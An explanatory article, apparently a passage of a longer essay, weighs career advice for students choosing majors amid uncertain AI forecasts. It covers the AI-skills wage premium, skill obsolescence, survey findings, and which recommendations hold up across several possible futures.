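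Someone who loves a subject has a better argument for choosing it. Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, told Gecker and Sanders that if she was going to be unemployed anyway, she might as well study art. This makes sense if she is sure that data science won't lead to a job. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-three chance of paying $30,000 a year more than art, and otherwise pays the same. Ignoring risk, she should choose art only if doing what she loves is worth more than $10,000 a year to her. She can decide what that is worth without forecasting AI, but she needs a forecast to estimate the chance that data science pays more.

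### Learning to work with AI

Learning to use AI is probably the most popular recommendation of the five. Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) found that Americans think colleges should teach AI but are wary of its effect on students' ability to learn. Fortune's *The computer science major is dying so that the AI literacy minor* (2026) reports that psychology, music and biology students are taking minors in AI. This advice brings customers to AI companies and gives universities new courses to sell.

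In 2025 the consultancy PwC, which also advises companies on adopting AI, reported that workers with AI skills earned 56 per cent more than others in the same occupation. The figure comes largely from job adverts, and employers who ask for AI skills may be richer firms looking for more experienced people, so the gap may not be due to the skills alone. The skills also include specialist ones such as machine learning, which a short course in using chatbots doesn't teach.

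Economists made a similar mistake with computers. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who didn't. Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found almost as large a premium in Germany for people who used pencils at work. People in better-paid jobs were more likely to use pencils, but the pencils weren't raising their pay. The same could be true of AI. The Danish study described earlier, which followed workers' actual pay, found no effect from AI use in its first two years.

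AI skills can also become outdated before a student graduates. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) lists "prompt engineering", or writing instructions for AI models, as an example of the AI skills it tracks in job adverts. By April 2025, The Wall Street Journal had run the headline *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete* about prompt engineers. Suppose a skill adds $5,000 to a graduate's first year of pay and loses half its value every two years. It is worth about $17,000 over her career if she learns it just before she starts work, but about $6,000 if she learns it three years earlier. She would therefore do better to learn particular tools late in her degree.

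Employers may not want a beginner to rely on AI either. In the CNBC poll, 35 per cent of workers thought junior staff should not be allowed to use it, and only 9 per cent would let them use it without restrictions. Some young people won't enjoy working with AI. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zoellner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, asked more than 7,000 Swiss 15-year-olds to choose between hypothetical occupations. The teenagers generally disliked working with generative AI, girls more than boys, but were more willing if its use was moderate, didn't raise the risk of automation and came with further training.

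Learning to use AI stops being an advantage if AI becomes so easy to use that everyone has the skill, or so capable that it needs no user. If that happens, a student who took a short course has lost only a few weeks, but she would risk much more by changing her whole degree for the same reason.

### How much each recommendation depends on a forecast

Most of these recommendations have a version that depends on one forecast and a more cautious version that would work in several possible futures.

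| Advice | Depends on one forecast | Survives several |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | Train for data-centre work because the boom will last | Get a licence that also covers homes, hospitals and repairs |
| Health care | Choose any health job because AI can't do it | Choose a licensed job with hands-on care and growing demand |
| Human skills | Rely on empathy because machines lack it | Combine work with people and a technical or practical skill |
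| Humanities | Expect employers to start paying more for generalists | Study a subject you value, at a price you can repay without a graduate job |
| AI skills | Build a degree around today's tools | Learn a field well enough to check AI's work in it |

The cautious versions aren't safe in every future. If robots learned physical work and AI handled most conversations, the first three would all lose much of their value. The cautious versions also have drawbacks. An electrician who avoids specialising in data centres may miss several years of very good pay, and a student who combines two subjects will know less about each.

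Pam Royall, head of enrolment services research at EAB, gives more cautious advice in an interview republished by WTOP. She tells students to choose a field that interests them rather than look for an "AI-proof" major, and to study at a college with internships and strong links to employers. Her company's clients are colleges, and she doesn't suggest skipping college. Her advice would make sense under almost any forecast, partly because it leaves the hardest choice open. The student with four offers could follow it and still not know whether to take the computing or the nursing degree.
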